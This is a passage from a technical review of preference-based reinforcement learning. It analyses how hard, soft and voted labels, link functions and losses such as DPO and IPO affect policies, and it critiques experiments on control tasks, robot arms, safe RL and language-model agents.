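Researchers ran into the same problem in language models. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues developed *Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO) out of concern that DPO learns policies that are too weakly regularised and end up deterministic. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that they expected this to happen when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. The hard labels in Dual-Feedback Actor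 meet that condition.

The policy may not collapse onto one action, because training can stop long before that happens or the form of the policy can prevent it. For continuous actions such as torques, the policy is often a bell curve over possible actions. A curve centred on a torque of 0.5 gives 0.4 a higher probability than 0.7, however narrow it is. If some labels prefer 0.7 to 0.4, narrowing the curve increases the loss on those labels, so the total loss can have a minimum at a width above zero. But that width depends on how often the labels conflict with the curve's shape, so it still doesn't measure the Q-value gaps.

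Fitting a reward model to hard labels doesn't recover the margins. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, look for the rewards between −1 and 1 that best explain a set of these labels. If no combination of state and action occurs twice, the best fit is +1 for every step of a winning segment and −1 for every step of a losing one. The two walking clips would get totals of 125 and −125, although the task reward put them only 25 points apart. Averaging the labels of repeated steps recovers a little information. A step that appears in winning segments 70% of the time gets an average of 0.4. But this average only measures how often the step was on the winning side, so a step worth 1,000 points may score no higher than one worth 10.

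### One choice for several situations

An agent can't always choose separately in every state. Its sensors may not distinguish two states, or its network may treat them alike. Suppose three equally common states look the same to an agent, so that it has to take the same action in all of them, and the actions earn the following:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
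| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C earns the most, but A beats each of the others in two states out of three, so a method that counts wins picks A. No method that uses only the hard labels can fix this, because they don't show whether C is the best action or the worst. If C earned 0.1 in every state, its total would be only 0.3, but all the hard labels would be the same.

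The structure comes from an example for language models in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025). In that example, the "states" are users' queries and the "actions" are skills that the model learned earlier. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for any training algorithm and any starting model, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly argues that rankings don't show how much quality on one prompt is worth giving up for quality on another.

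This worst-case result assumes that the model receives far more kinds of query than it can distinguish. A robot with good sensors and a flexible network is at less risk, though a small network controlling a complicated body may still have to compromise.

Labels drawn at random work better here because how often each action wins depends on the difference in reward. With β = 1, C loses to A in state 1 52.5% of the time if it earns 0.9 there, but 71% if it earns 0.1. When C earns 0.9 in state 1, it wins about 55% of its comparisons with A over all three states, so the labels now favour the right action.

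Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result of this kind. If labels follow a Bradley–Terry model of the returns, an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from them in the same order of episodes as if it saw each episode's total reward. The proof requires candidate functions that can closely approximate the true rewards and values, and it leaves out a constant that depends on β and can matter a lot in practice. At β = 1, an option that is worse by 9 points wins about once in 8,000 comparisons and one that is worse by 12 points wins about once in 160,000, so few datasets are large enough to tell the two gaps apart.

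Zhao and colleagues report that their impossibility result still holds under a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores. Chen and colleagues exponentiate the returns, so the two results are based on different versions of the model.

### How voting hardens a label

Combining randomly drawn labels can discard information about how much two rewards differ. In the grid task that Khorasani and colleagues use, simulated annotators compare two trajectories. Each annotator votes at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, and the majority decides the label.

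When 500 annotators decide by majority vote, they produce almost the same label for a gap of 0.2 between two returns as for a gap of 20. With a gap of 0.2, each annotator has a 55% chance of voting for the better trajectory, which therefore gets 275 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. Half the votes would be 250, more than two standard deviations below that average, so the better trajectory wins about 99% of the time. With 100 annotators, it would win about 84% of the time. With a gap of 1, a single annotator is right 73% of the time, and a panel of 500 is almost always right.

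Khorasani and colleagues say the panel simulates the noise in human feedback, but a vote among 500 annotators removes nearly all of it. They also ran larger grids, including one with panels of 100 annotators and with a single annotator, and report the same pattern of results.

Whether reducing the votes to a single winner does harm depends on how the algorithm uses the label. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, suggest combining several sources by majority vote to get a more sensitive judge. This suits their algorithm, which only needs to know which of two policies is better. An algorithm that tries to recover how much better one is than the other is better off with the vote share. Recording 275 votes out of 500 as a soft label of 0.55 takes no extra work.

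### A lottery that wins on average and loses most comparisons

Luck can also reverse the order. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. B's average reward is 10, but A gives the higher reward in 90% of comparisons.

A scripted teacher that compares one outcome of each prefers A whenever B pays nothing, which is 90% of the time. If the teacher draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the probability is

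$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9 \times \sigma(1) + 0.1 \times \sigma(-99) \approx 0.9 \times 0.73 + 0 = 0.66$$

The labels still favour A. But a program that compares the true Q-values, 1 for A and 10 for B, picks B every time if it gives hard labels, and with probability 0.9999 if it samples them from a Bradley–Terry model.

A policy trained with the direct preference loss at α = 1 chooses A as often as the labels favour it. It earns 1.9 on average with the 90% labels and 4.1 with the 66% labels. A reward model fitted to either set gives A the higher reward, so a policy that maximises it always takes A and earns 1. The best policy always takes B and earns 10. Collecting more labels only makes the wrong ranking more certain, and so does a majority vote over many plays of the lottery.

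Comparing outcomes before averaging them discards the size of the rewards. A rare reward of 100 counts as one win, just as a reward of 2 would. A Q-value and the mean of several rollouts are already averages over outcomes, so comparing them takes the size of a rare reward into account.

Averaging works even with small batches. If the program compares the mean of *D* plays of each action, B wins whenever at least one of its plays hits the jackpot (for *D* below 100). That happens more than half the time with seven or more plays, and 90% of the time with 22. Zhang and Ying prove a general version of this. Two policies may be impossible to rank from comparisons if their values differ by less than a certain amount, and the bound on that amount shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Comparing more batches of the same size doesn't reduce it. They add that people may be bad at judging the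 average of a large batch, which a program can calculate.

A smaller β also helps, because the logistic function is nearly a straight line close to zero, and a straight line preserves averages. With β = 0.01, B wins 52% of comparisons between single plays, which is the right order, but the program would need roughly 2,000 labels to reliably distinguish so small a lead from chance.

The problem is much smaller in a deterministic simulator with fixed starting conditions, where the agent's own random choices are the only source of luck. It is more serious in settings such as games with dice or a robot that sometimes slips.

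### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Computing labels from Q-values or advantages avoids the lottery problem, but the algorithm that learns from the labels may make a wrong assumption about what they compare. The usual reward model assumes that each label compares two sums of rewards. If the labels instead compare sums of advantages under the best policy, the fitted function approximates the advantage, and the agent then uses it as a reward. Knox and colleagues studied the effects of this error.

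If the function is exact, the mistake does no harm. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking a best action. In the earlier example of walking to a goal, a right step has an advantage of 0 and a wrong one −2. An agent that maximises the sum of advantages still walks straight to the goal. It learns faster than with the original reward, because the advantage immediately distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

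A fitted function is rarely exact, and the labels leave one thing about it undetermined. Adding the same constant to every step changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so every comparison comes out as before. But the constant can change what the agent does:

- With 1.5 added, a right step is worth 1.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The agent can step away from the goal and back again for a profit of 1, and do this forever without finishing.
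- With 0.5 subtracted, even perfect play costs 0.5 per step. In a task where the agent should keep a pole balanced, it may do better by dropping the pole at once to end the episode.

In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds with computed labels, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted which method would do better, based on whether the agent could increase its total reward by going in circles. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. They conclude that mistaking the function for a reward is not ruinous on average, but warn that it often gives the agent an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or prolonging it.

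One remedy is to add segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for every further step. This gave the learned function a fixed zero point and moved the best action's score closer to its correct value. Another remedy is to shift the function so that the best action in each state scores exactly 0. Knox and colleagues advise against the shift in general, because it can change the best policy if the labels compared rewards. Nobody can be sure which quantity a person compared, but the designer of a labelling program knows which one it compares. If it compares advantages, it is simpler still to skip the reward step and take the action with the highest learned advantage, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action is highest.

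### When the assumed link is wrong

An algorithm needs the formula that produced the label frequencies to turn them back into margins. Zhang and Ying call this formula the link function, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function. Suppose instead that the chance of winning is 0.5 plus a tenth of the gap, up to a maximum of 1. Gaps of 1, 4 and 5 then give win rates of 60%, 90% and 100%. Converting these rates back with a logistic link and β = 1 gives gaps of 0.4, 2.2 and infinity, which are in the right order but badly wrong in size.

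Several of these label programs depart from the logistic link. If a scripted teacher always prefers the higher return but flips 10% of its labels, the better clip wins 90% of the time regardless of the gap in return, so under a Bradley–Terry model every gap appears to be 2.2. A majority vote makes the link much steeper, and in the lottery, luck distorts it so much that the better action loses most comparisons.

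Zhang and Ying's algorithm avoids the problem by using only the direction of each comparison. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the old and new policies, and asks which did better. It then moves the parameters towards the change if the new policy won and away from it if the old one did. They compared it with ZPG, their earlier algorithm, which makes similar random changes but uses an assumed logistic link to estimate how much better one policy is. They also tested an evolution strategy, which makes random changes and keeps the policy that wins, and so needs no link. The average returns on two simulated robots, over 50 runs, were:

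| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, logistic labels | HalfCheetah, linear labels | Hopper, logistic labels | Hopper, linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG was slightly ahead when the link it used was correct, but it lost 248 to 388 points when the link was wrong, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's drop to the wrong link. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the evolution strategy doesn't use a link and its results also changed, falling by 415 points on one robot and rising by 55 on the other. Even with the wrong link, ZPG stayed well ahead of the evolution strategy. Zhang and Ying's explanation is that ZPG still moves in the right direction and only the size of its steps is wrong.

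Researchers who compute preference labels from rewards can avoid a mismatch by using the same formula to generate the labels and to learn from them. But an algorithm tuned this way may do worse with human labels, because nobody knows exactly how people's preferences depend on reward.

### Keeping the margins, and reasons not to

The easiest remedy is to keep the soft label. The program has both scores when it makes the comparison, so it can store the 0.62 probability that the first action is preferred to the second, instead of recording only that the first action won. In the three-action example, this restores the theorem's policy. But the designer then has to choose β, and the scale of the reward matters again. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 without changing β or α raises the policy's probability for the top action from 0.67 to 0.99995.

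Weighting each hard label by its margin doesn't fix the collapse. If a pair with a margin of 1 counts twice as much as a pair with a margin of 0.5, both pairs' loss terms still shrink towards zero as the policy becomes more extreme. The weights affect which pairs the policy learns first, but the loss still has no minimum.

Giving each pair a target does work. The program can penalise the squared difference between the policy's log-probability gap and β/α times the Q-value gap. For the three actions, the targets are 1, 1 and 2, and the policy that meets them all again has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But the algorithm is then learning from differences in reward, and hardly from comparisons.

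IPO also uses a squared penalty, but with the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for close pairs and weakens it for clear ones. Suppose the target is 1 and the policy starts from equal probabilities. The three actions can't all be 1 apart, because the gap between the first and last is the sum of the other two. The best compromise has gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, which gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. IPO therefore prevents the collapse, but it would produce the same policy from Q-values of 1,000, 1 and 0.

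The compromise also depends on which pairs the program samples, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows for IPO in general. If the worst action makes up 80% of the sampled actions and the others 10% each, the top two probabilities become 0.46 and 0.38. *Preference as Reward* also objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two actions in a pair. If the pairs don't link all the actions, many policies fit equally well, and some are far from the starting policy.

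Thresholds make the labels more accurate by dropping close pairs, but the remaining labels are still all-or-nothing. With a threshold of 0.6, only the comparison between the first and third actions remains, so the labels no longer determine the second action's probability. Recording close pairs as ties works better. If the program labels the two gaps of 0.5 as ties and the gap of 1 as a win, the ties penalize large differences between the actions' probabilities, and the loss has a minimum again, at probabilities of about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04.

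Ignoring margins also has advantages. Rescaling the reward doesn't change hard labels, so the same setting can work for tasks whose returns differ by a factor of a thousand. Hard labels also limit the damage from outliers. If a simulator fault adds 10,000 points to one clip, a squared penalty with margin targets would distort the whole policy to fit that clip, whereas a hard label would record only one undeserved win. Soft labels give similar protection because a logistic function can't exceed 1.

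The same protection causes the error in the lottery. When the program compares single outcomes, it gives B's jackpot of 100 no more influence than it would give a false reward from a simulator fault, even though the jackpot is real and is the only reason to choose B. A program can keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm by averaging the outcomes before comparing them, provided the average is accurate.

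## Does training on these labels match training on the reward?

Several research teams report that agents trained on computed labels do at least as well as agents trained directly on the reward. Most of their experiments also change something else, such as the starting policy or the amount of data, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the labels.

### Six control tasks

In the closest test, Khorasani and colleagues compared Dual-Feedback Actor with SAC, the algorithm it modifies, on six simulated tasks. The agents had to control the two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a humanoid with 17 joints, a three-link swimmer, a cart that balances a pole, and a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley (Mountain Car). Each agent trained for 10 million steps with each of five random seeds. The two algorithms had the same network sizes, learning rates and replay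 buffer, and differed mainly in how the policy learned from the critic. SAC's policy learned directly from the critic's scores, while Dual-Feedback Actor's learned from 256 new pairs ranked by the critic at each update.

Dual-Feedback Actor matched or beat SAC on the walker, hopper, swimmer and humanoid. Khorasani and colleagues make the same claim for the pole task, but only in the caption to their graphs. They publish learning curves with 90% intervals but no table of final returns, so the size of any advantage is hard to judge. Using only five runs also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the final returns have a standard deviation of 500 points, a standard 90% interval extends about 480 points on either side of the mean. Even where the curves appear to match, the true average returns could therefore differ by several hundred points in either direction.

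On Mountain Car, Dual-Feedback Actor learned a good policy, while Khorasani and colleagues found no settings that let SAC learn at all. They note that others have had the same trouble. The environment gives 100 points for reaching the top and deducts a little for the force used at every step, so an agent that never reaches the top learns to sit still. Khorasani and colleagues don't explain how Dual-Feedback Actor avoided this, even though its critic learned from the same deductions. The cause could be the comparisons or some other difference in how the two agents explored.

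Dual-Feedback Actor's learning curves were also smoother than SAC's. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that the computed pairs filter out noise, which is plausible. If the critic's estimates for two actions change from 41.0 and 41.6 to 38 and 55, SAC's update changes a lot but the label stays the same. The researchers also tried to smooth SAC's curves by lowering its learning rate, but this reduced its average return.

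The extra computation was modest. Training took 8 hours instead of 6.5 on the pole task, and 9 hours instead of 8 on the swimmer. Dual-Feedback Actor also needed fewer steps to converge on the swimmer and Mountain Car, which offset some of the extra computation.

### The reward is still in use

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that "numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance" as long as the labels agree with the best possible Q-values. But in their control experiments, the critic still learns from the reward at every step, and the program computes the labels from the critic's estimates. Without the rewards, the critic would have nothing to learn from, and the labels would be useless.

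The policy update uses only the order of two Q-values and ignores the size of the gap between them. Its performance is a real result, since an update with less information could easily have done worse. But only the policy does without this information, and the agent as a whole receives exactly as much reward information as SAC.

A direct test of the claim would train a critic to a high standard, record a large set of labels from it, and then train a new policy on those labels alone, with no access to the critic or the rewards. This would also meet the condition about optimal Q-values, which the experiment didn't meet because its labels came from a critic that was still learning. The results also don't confirm the theorem about recovering SAC's policy, because that theorem doesn't cover hard labels.

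### How strong was the baseline?

Haarnoja and colleagues, who introduced SAC in 2018, used rather different settings from those in this comparison:

| Setting | Khorasani and colleagues | Haarnoja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | 64 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Replay buffer | 20,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| Target update rate | 0.1 on three tasks, 0.005 or 0.01 on the others | 0.005 |

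SAC estimates the value of the next state with a second copy of the critic, which follows the critic gradually to keep the estimates stable. The target update rate sets how quickly it follows. At a rate of 0.1, the copy closes a tenth of the gap at every update, 20 times as fast as at 0.005. The buffer is also very short. The agents ran in 32 copies of each environment at once, so a buffer of 20,000 steps holds only the last 625 from each copy, while an episode on the walker can last 1,000.

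A short buffer and a fast-moving copy both tend to make a critic less stable, so these settings may cause some of SAC's fluctuations. They would also give an advantage to an update that ignores the size of the critic's estimates, though that advantage might be smaller with a stable critic.

Khorasani and colleagues searched for good settings for each algorithm, and most of the final values are the same for both. But the weight on randomness was higher for SAC on the walker and Mountain Car (0.1, versus 0.01 for Dual-Feedback Actor), and also on the hopper and the pole task. More random actions make an agent's returns vary more, so this difference could also have made SAC's curves rougher.

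Some simple variations would have helped to explain the results, but the published tests on the control tasks don't include them:

- Replacing hard labels with soft ones would show whether discarding the margins helps or hurts.
- Taking the second action at random, or from the current policy, would show whether the search for the nearest state is worth its cost.
- Training the policy to imitate the winner, without pushing down the loser, would show whether the agent needs pairs at all.

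The only setting that Khorasani and colleagues vary systematically is α, and they do so in a much smaller task.

### A grid where the agent never sees the reward

In that task, the agent starts in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid and takes 20 steps. About half the cells hold a reward drawn from a bell curve around zero, so some are penalties. Each move has a 0.4 probability of going in the opposite direction from the one the agent chose. Khorasani and colleagues hide the rewards from the agent, which learns only from votes on pairs of trajectories.

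This test comes closer to training without the reward, but the votes come from 500 simulated annotators rather than people, and their majority almost always picks the trajectory with the higher return. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn from accurate rankings of returns.

Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster and collected more reward than agents trained on a fitted reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. It also came close to an agent trained with PPO on the true reward. That agent received a reward at every step, whereas Dual-Feedback Actor received one preference label for each pair of whole trajectories.

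The comparison with reward models is uneven in the number of labels. One reward model learned from 200,000 environment steps and the other from 400,000, which correspond to 5,000 and 10,000 labelled pairs at 40 steps per pair of trajectories. The listed settings for Dual-Feedback Actor are one new pair per update and 100,000 updates, so a full run would use 100,000 labels. Khorasani and colleagues say that all methods had the same number of environment interactions. But labels from human annotators would usually cost far more than simulated steps, so a fair test would have to equalise the labels.

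The other two baselines learn from comparisons without a reward model. One is an online version of DPO, which collects new pairs during training. The other is Zhang and Ying's ZPG. Its code was not public, so Khorasani and colleagues wrote their own version but could not get it to perform well. Their result is weak evidence of how the original would have performed.

They found the same pattern on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. These are all easy problems for a learning algorithm. The policy for the smallest grid is a table of 100 numbers, one for each of four actions in 25 cells, so 100,000 labels would provide 1,000 per number.

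The agent learned almost nothing with α = 1, did better between 0.2 and 0.6, and did best with α = 0.001. To see why, suppose the policy gives each action in the winning trajectory a probability of 0.4 and each action in the losing one 0.2. Over 20 steps, the log-probabilities of the two trajectories differ by 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. With α = 1, the predicted probability of the label is already 0.999999, so the pair has almost no further effect on the policy. With α = 0.001, the predicted probability is 0.503, so the pair still has nearly its full effect.

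At such a small α, the loss is almost a straight line:

$$-\log \sigma(\alpha \Delta) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\Delta$$

where Δ is the gap between the log-probabilities. Each comparison then raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's by the same amount, however far apart they already are. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm would make the same update if it gave the winner a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of −1. The best setting in this task thus comes very close to direct reinforcement learning on wins and losses.

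Performance fell again at α = 10⁻⁸. Khorasani and colleagues say the policy becomes too random there, although their theorem implies that a smaller α should make it less random. More likely, the policy barely moves from its random starting point. The gradient shrinks in proportion to α, and their optimiser, Adam, can't fully compensate for gradients that small.

### Robot arms and progress labels

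Luu and colleagues trained robot policies on their own progress labels. They also trained some on labels computed from the benchmark's reward and others by reinforcement learning on the reward itself. Khorasani and colleagues' experiments lack this comparison.

The five tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can, placing a square nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. All policies began with a success rate of about 40%. The preference methods used segments to train the policy with a direct preference loss that, like DPO, compares the policy with a frozen copy of its starting point. The reinforcement learning method was Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization, a version of PPO for policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise.

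With progress labels, the success rates rose to 97% for the cube, 89% for the can, 72% for the nut, 59% for the hammer and 56% for the frame. For the cube, can and nut, the benchmark's reward gives continuous feedback, and labels computed from it worked about as well as progress labels, with one exception. For the hammer and frame, progress labels worked better, because the reward comes only at the end and leaves most segments nearly tied.

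Progress labels also beat direct reinforcement learning on average, but the test conditions favoured preference training. Luu and colleagues gave the PPO-based method about as many new attempts as their own method, roughly 500 per task. PPO discards its data after a few updates and normally needs far more attempts, while the preference methods could make 1,000 passes through their recorded segments. The result therefore suggests that comparisons work well with a small fixed set of attempts, but it doesn't show which method would do better with many new ones.

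The preference methods also had about 120 expert demonstrations in their training data (80 for the frame). These made a large difference to the success rates, in per cent:

| Demonstrations in the training data | Cube | Can | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 44.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| 0 | 32.7 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 |

The rows differ only in the segments that the policy trained on, and the program scored progress against the same reference demonstrations in all of them. Without expert segments, training improved performance on two tasks and worsened it on the third. An expert's segment will often win its comparison, so when expert segments are included, a good part of the improvement probably comes from imitating experts. A policy trained by PPO on its own attempts has no expert segments to imitate.

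Imitation doesn't fully explain the results, however. Luu and colleagues also trained policies to copy the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts, and those policies did worse than policies trained on labels from the true reward. The policies trained on labels had the advantage of learning from failed attempts too.

They ran a similar test with GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. For each of ten household tasks, it had five demonstrations and 20 attempts of its own. Training on progress labels raised its average success rate from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for copying the demonstrations and the successful attempts. Success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket improved most, from 18% to 65%. With every method, the model succeeded at putting two coffee pots on a stove in at most 3% of trials.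 All 20 recorded attempts at that task had failed, and comparing them with one another and with the five demonstrations was not enough.

The source of the score mattered more than training the policy on pairs. Luu and colleagues replaced their progress measure with three pretrained models that score how well images or video match a task. On the cube task, training on these models' labels gave success rates of 36%, 53% and 39%, and two of the three left the policy worse than before training. The loss and the robot's attempts were the same as in the run that reached 97%.

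### Keeping the margins in a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps. The policy has to favour actions with a high Q-value while staying close to the recorded actions, for which Q-value estimates are more reliable. In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) turn this into a problem about pairs of actions, but without hard labels. They object that DPO doesn't capture how much better one action is than another.

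Their method first fits a model *b* of how often the dataset's agents took each action in each state, and trains a critic on the rewards much as SAC does. It then draws two actions from the current policy and adjusts the policy so that

$$\log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} \;\approx\; Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{b(a_1 \mid s)}{b(a_2 \mid s)}$$

by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. The constant λ sets how much the recorded behaviour counts, and they use 1 throughout. Suppose the first action has a Q-value of 2.0 and the second 1.5, but the first is half as common in the data. The right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the policy should take the first action about 0.82 times as often as the second. If the first action's Q-value were 4.0, the policy should take it about six times as often. A hard label would be the same in both cases.

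The standard benchmark, D4RL, scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. Averaged over nine datasets of walking and running robots, and over six in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, the published scores are:

| Method | Learns from | Robots | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Preference Regression | reward, through pairs | 91.3 | 82.8 |
| ReBRAC | reward | 88.5 | 76.9 |
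| Diffusion Q-learning | reward | 87.9 | 69.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | reward | 76.7 | 63.0 |
| OPPO | preferences | 79.7 | not reported |

Most of the pairwise method's advantage in the mazes comes from the two largest, where it scored 70 and 72 and ReBRAC scored 60 and 54. It had this advantage even though ReBRAC's developers tuned their method separately for each dataset, while Srinivasan and Knottenbelt used the same λ throughout.

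The table compares complete algorithms, using scores copied from each method's own paper. A narrower test used critics that learn only the value of the dataset's existing behaviour, so the algorithm improves on that behaviour just once. The pairwise method averaged 80.0 on six of the robot datasets, against 68.1 and 73.8 for two earlier methods that also improve the policy once from such a critic. This is stronger evidence that the gain comes from the policy update, although the critics still differed in detail. Comparing the method with a version that has the same critic and behaviour model but uses SAC's usual update would isolate the update's effect.

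These results support learning from pairs of actions, but only when the method keeps the size of the Q-value gap, so they are not evidence for hard labels.

### Labels from a safety cost

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) use hard labels in *PREFINE*. They start with a policy that earns a high reward but behaves unsafely, for example by exceeding a speed limit, and try to make it safer with comparisons. Each recorded trajectory has a total cost, which counts unsafe behaviour. A program marks a trajectory safe if its cost is below a threshold, and selects 100 safe trajectories with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones.

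The program needs pairs of actions, so it matches each recorded action with one that the current policy proposes in the same state. It labels the recorded action as better if the trajectory is safe, and the proposed action as better if the trajectory is unsafe. It never checks whether the proposed action is safe, so if the policy proposes braking where a safe trajectory happened to accelerate, the program still labels accelerating as better. Verma and colleagues accept some wrong labels of this kind, and add a second term to the loss that trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectories.

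They tested the method on 12 tasks with five random seeds and three cost thresholds. The benchmark scales the cost so that a policy counts as safe below 1. The averages over the tasks work out as follows:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitating safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| Preference loss without imitation | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 of 12 |
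| SafeDICE (imitation with a learned cost) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 of 12 |
| CPQ (Q-learning on rewards and costs) | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE had the lowest average cost and the highest reward of any method designed to be safe. On one task, it trained in about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE and CPQ needed more than 10. Verma and colleagues' claim that it keeps expert-level performance holds for some tasks but not others. A four-legged runner kept its reward of 0.93 while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13, but a rolling ball lost more than half its reward. On average, the policies lost a quarter of their reward.

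CPQ is the only method in the table that applies reinforcement learning directly to the numerical rewards and costs, and it earned very low rewards. However, it learned from scratch, while PREFINE started with a policy that was already good at the task. Training with the preference loss but without imitation started from the same policy and halved its average reward. Apparently, the comparisons made the policy safer and the imitation term preserved its skill.

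Verma and colleagues also tried taking the second action from the nearest recorded state, which is how Dual-Feedback Actor forms its pairs. When the dataset had no suitable action, they used the policy's proposal instead. This version produced more contradictory labels by their measure. At the end of the period they measured, about 60% of the walker's labels were contradictory, compared with 38% when every second action came from the policy. The measure is unclear, because they describe it both as the share of false labels and as the share of pairs in which one action is marked safe and the other unsafe, which is how a correct pair should look. The result is still a reason to test the nearest-state method against taking every second action from the policy, which is simpler and takes much less computation than searching a buffer.

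### Language-model agents

When language models answer questions, write code or use websites, a program can often compute the reward by checking, for example, whether the answer is correct or the booking went through. To use DPO, researchers have to turn the results of these checks into preference pairs.

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) let an agent attempt a set of tasks, paired its failures with successful attempts, and trained it on the pairs. The improved agent's new attempts supplied the failures for the next round. Earlier methods had trained agents only on experts' successes.

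*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applied a similar cycle to reasoning problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and solutions with a correct answer beat those with a wrong one. The training objective adds a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the winning solution. DPO alone can fail to raise it, because its loss depends only on the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If the winner's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the loser's from 0.10 to 0.005, the loss falls even though the correct solution has become less likely. The extra term guards against this, as the imitation term does in PREFINE. The method outperformed standard DPO and training on correct solutions alone.

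*Agent Q* (2024) first trained a web agent with DPO on pairs labelled by task outcome. The agent improved but stayed below human performance because it explored too few alternatives. The next version added Monte Carlo tree search. At each web page, the language model proposes a fixed number of actions. The search tries some of them, follows the consequences, and uses the results to update the value of each earlier action. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, notes that the agent also critiques its own steps and learns with DPO from successful and failed attempts.

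The values in the tree can label single actions as well as whole attempts. Suppose opening a date picker led to a completed booking in six of eight trials, and clicking on an advertisement did so in one of eight. A program can then label the first action as preferred on that page, even if some attempts that began with it failed later. Fürnkranz and colleagues used rollouts in much the same way to compare pushes on a cart, but here a language model narrows down the choice of actions.

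Repeated rounds of this kind have since become common. *LegalDrill* (2026) cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 in which a model generates new pairs each round with help from the environment or a stronger model, then trains on them with DPO.

Training on pairs could beat standard DPO or imitation without being better than direct reinforcement learning on the same checks. When the reward is only pass or fail, arithmetic suggests that the two methods should start out very similar. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. A common form of direct reinforcement learning scores each answer 1 or 0 and subtracts the average, 0.25. Each correct answer then gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

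A program that pairs each correct answer with each wrong one produces 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. When DPO training begins, the policy is identical to the frozen model, so every pair has equal weight. Each correct answer wins six pairs and each wrong one loses two, for net effects of +6 and −2, which is the same three-to-one ratio. The first update therefore points in the same direction with either method. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, neither method updates the policy on that problem.

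The methods diverge after that. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates more widely than the frozen model did, while direct reinforcement learning usually draws new answers and scores them. The choice of pairs also affects how much each problem counts. If the program keeps one pair per problem, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts counts as much as one that it solves four times. In direct reinforcement learning, the problem solved four times would count more than twice as much.

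When scores have more than two levels, training on the labels and training on the reward diverge at the first update. Suppose three answers score 10, 9 and 0. Subtracting the average gives weights of 3.67, 2.67 and −6.33, so training on the reward makes the two good answers more likely. With hard labels, the best answer wins twice, the worst loses twice, and the middle one wins once and loses once. The comparisons therefore have no net effect on the middle answer, even though it is nearly as good as the best.

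### Using the score without forming pairs

The loss of margins in that last example is avoidable, since anyone who can compute the labels also has the scores. What makes pairs attractive for language models is that they remove an unknown quantity. Suppose the aim is to maximise the reward *r* while staying close to a starting model π_ref, with a constant τ that sets how strongly the policy should stay close. The best policy then satisfies

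$$\tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

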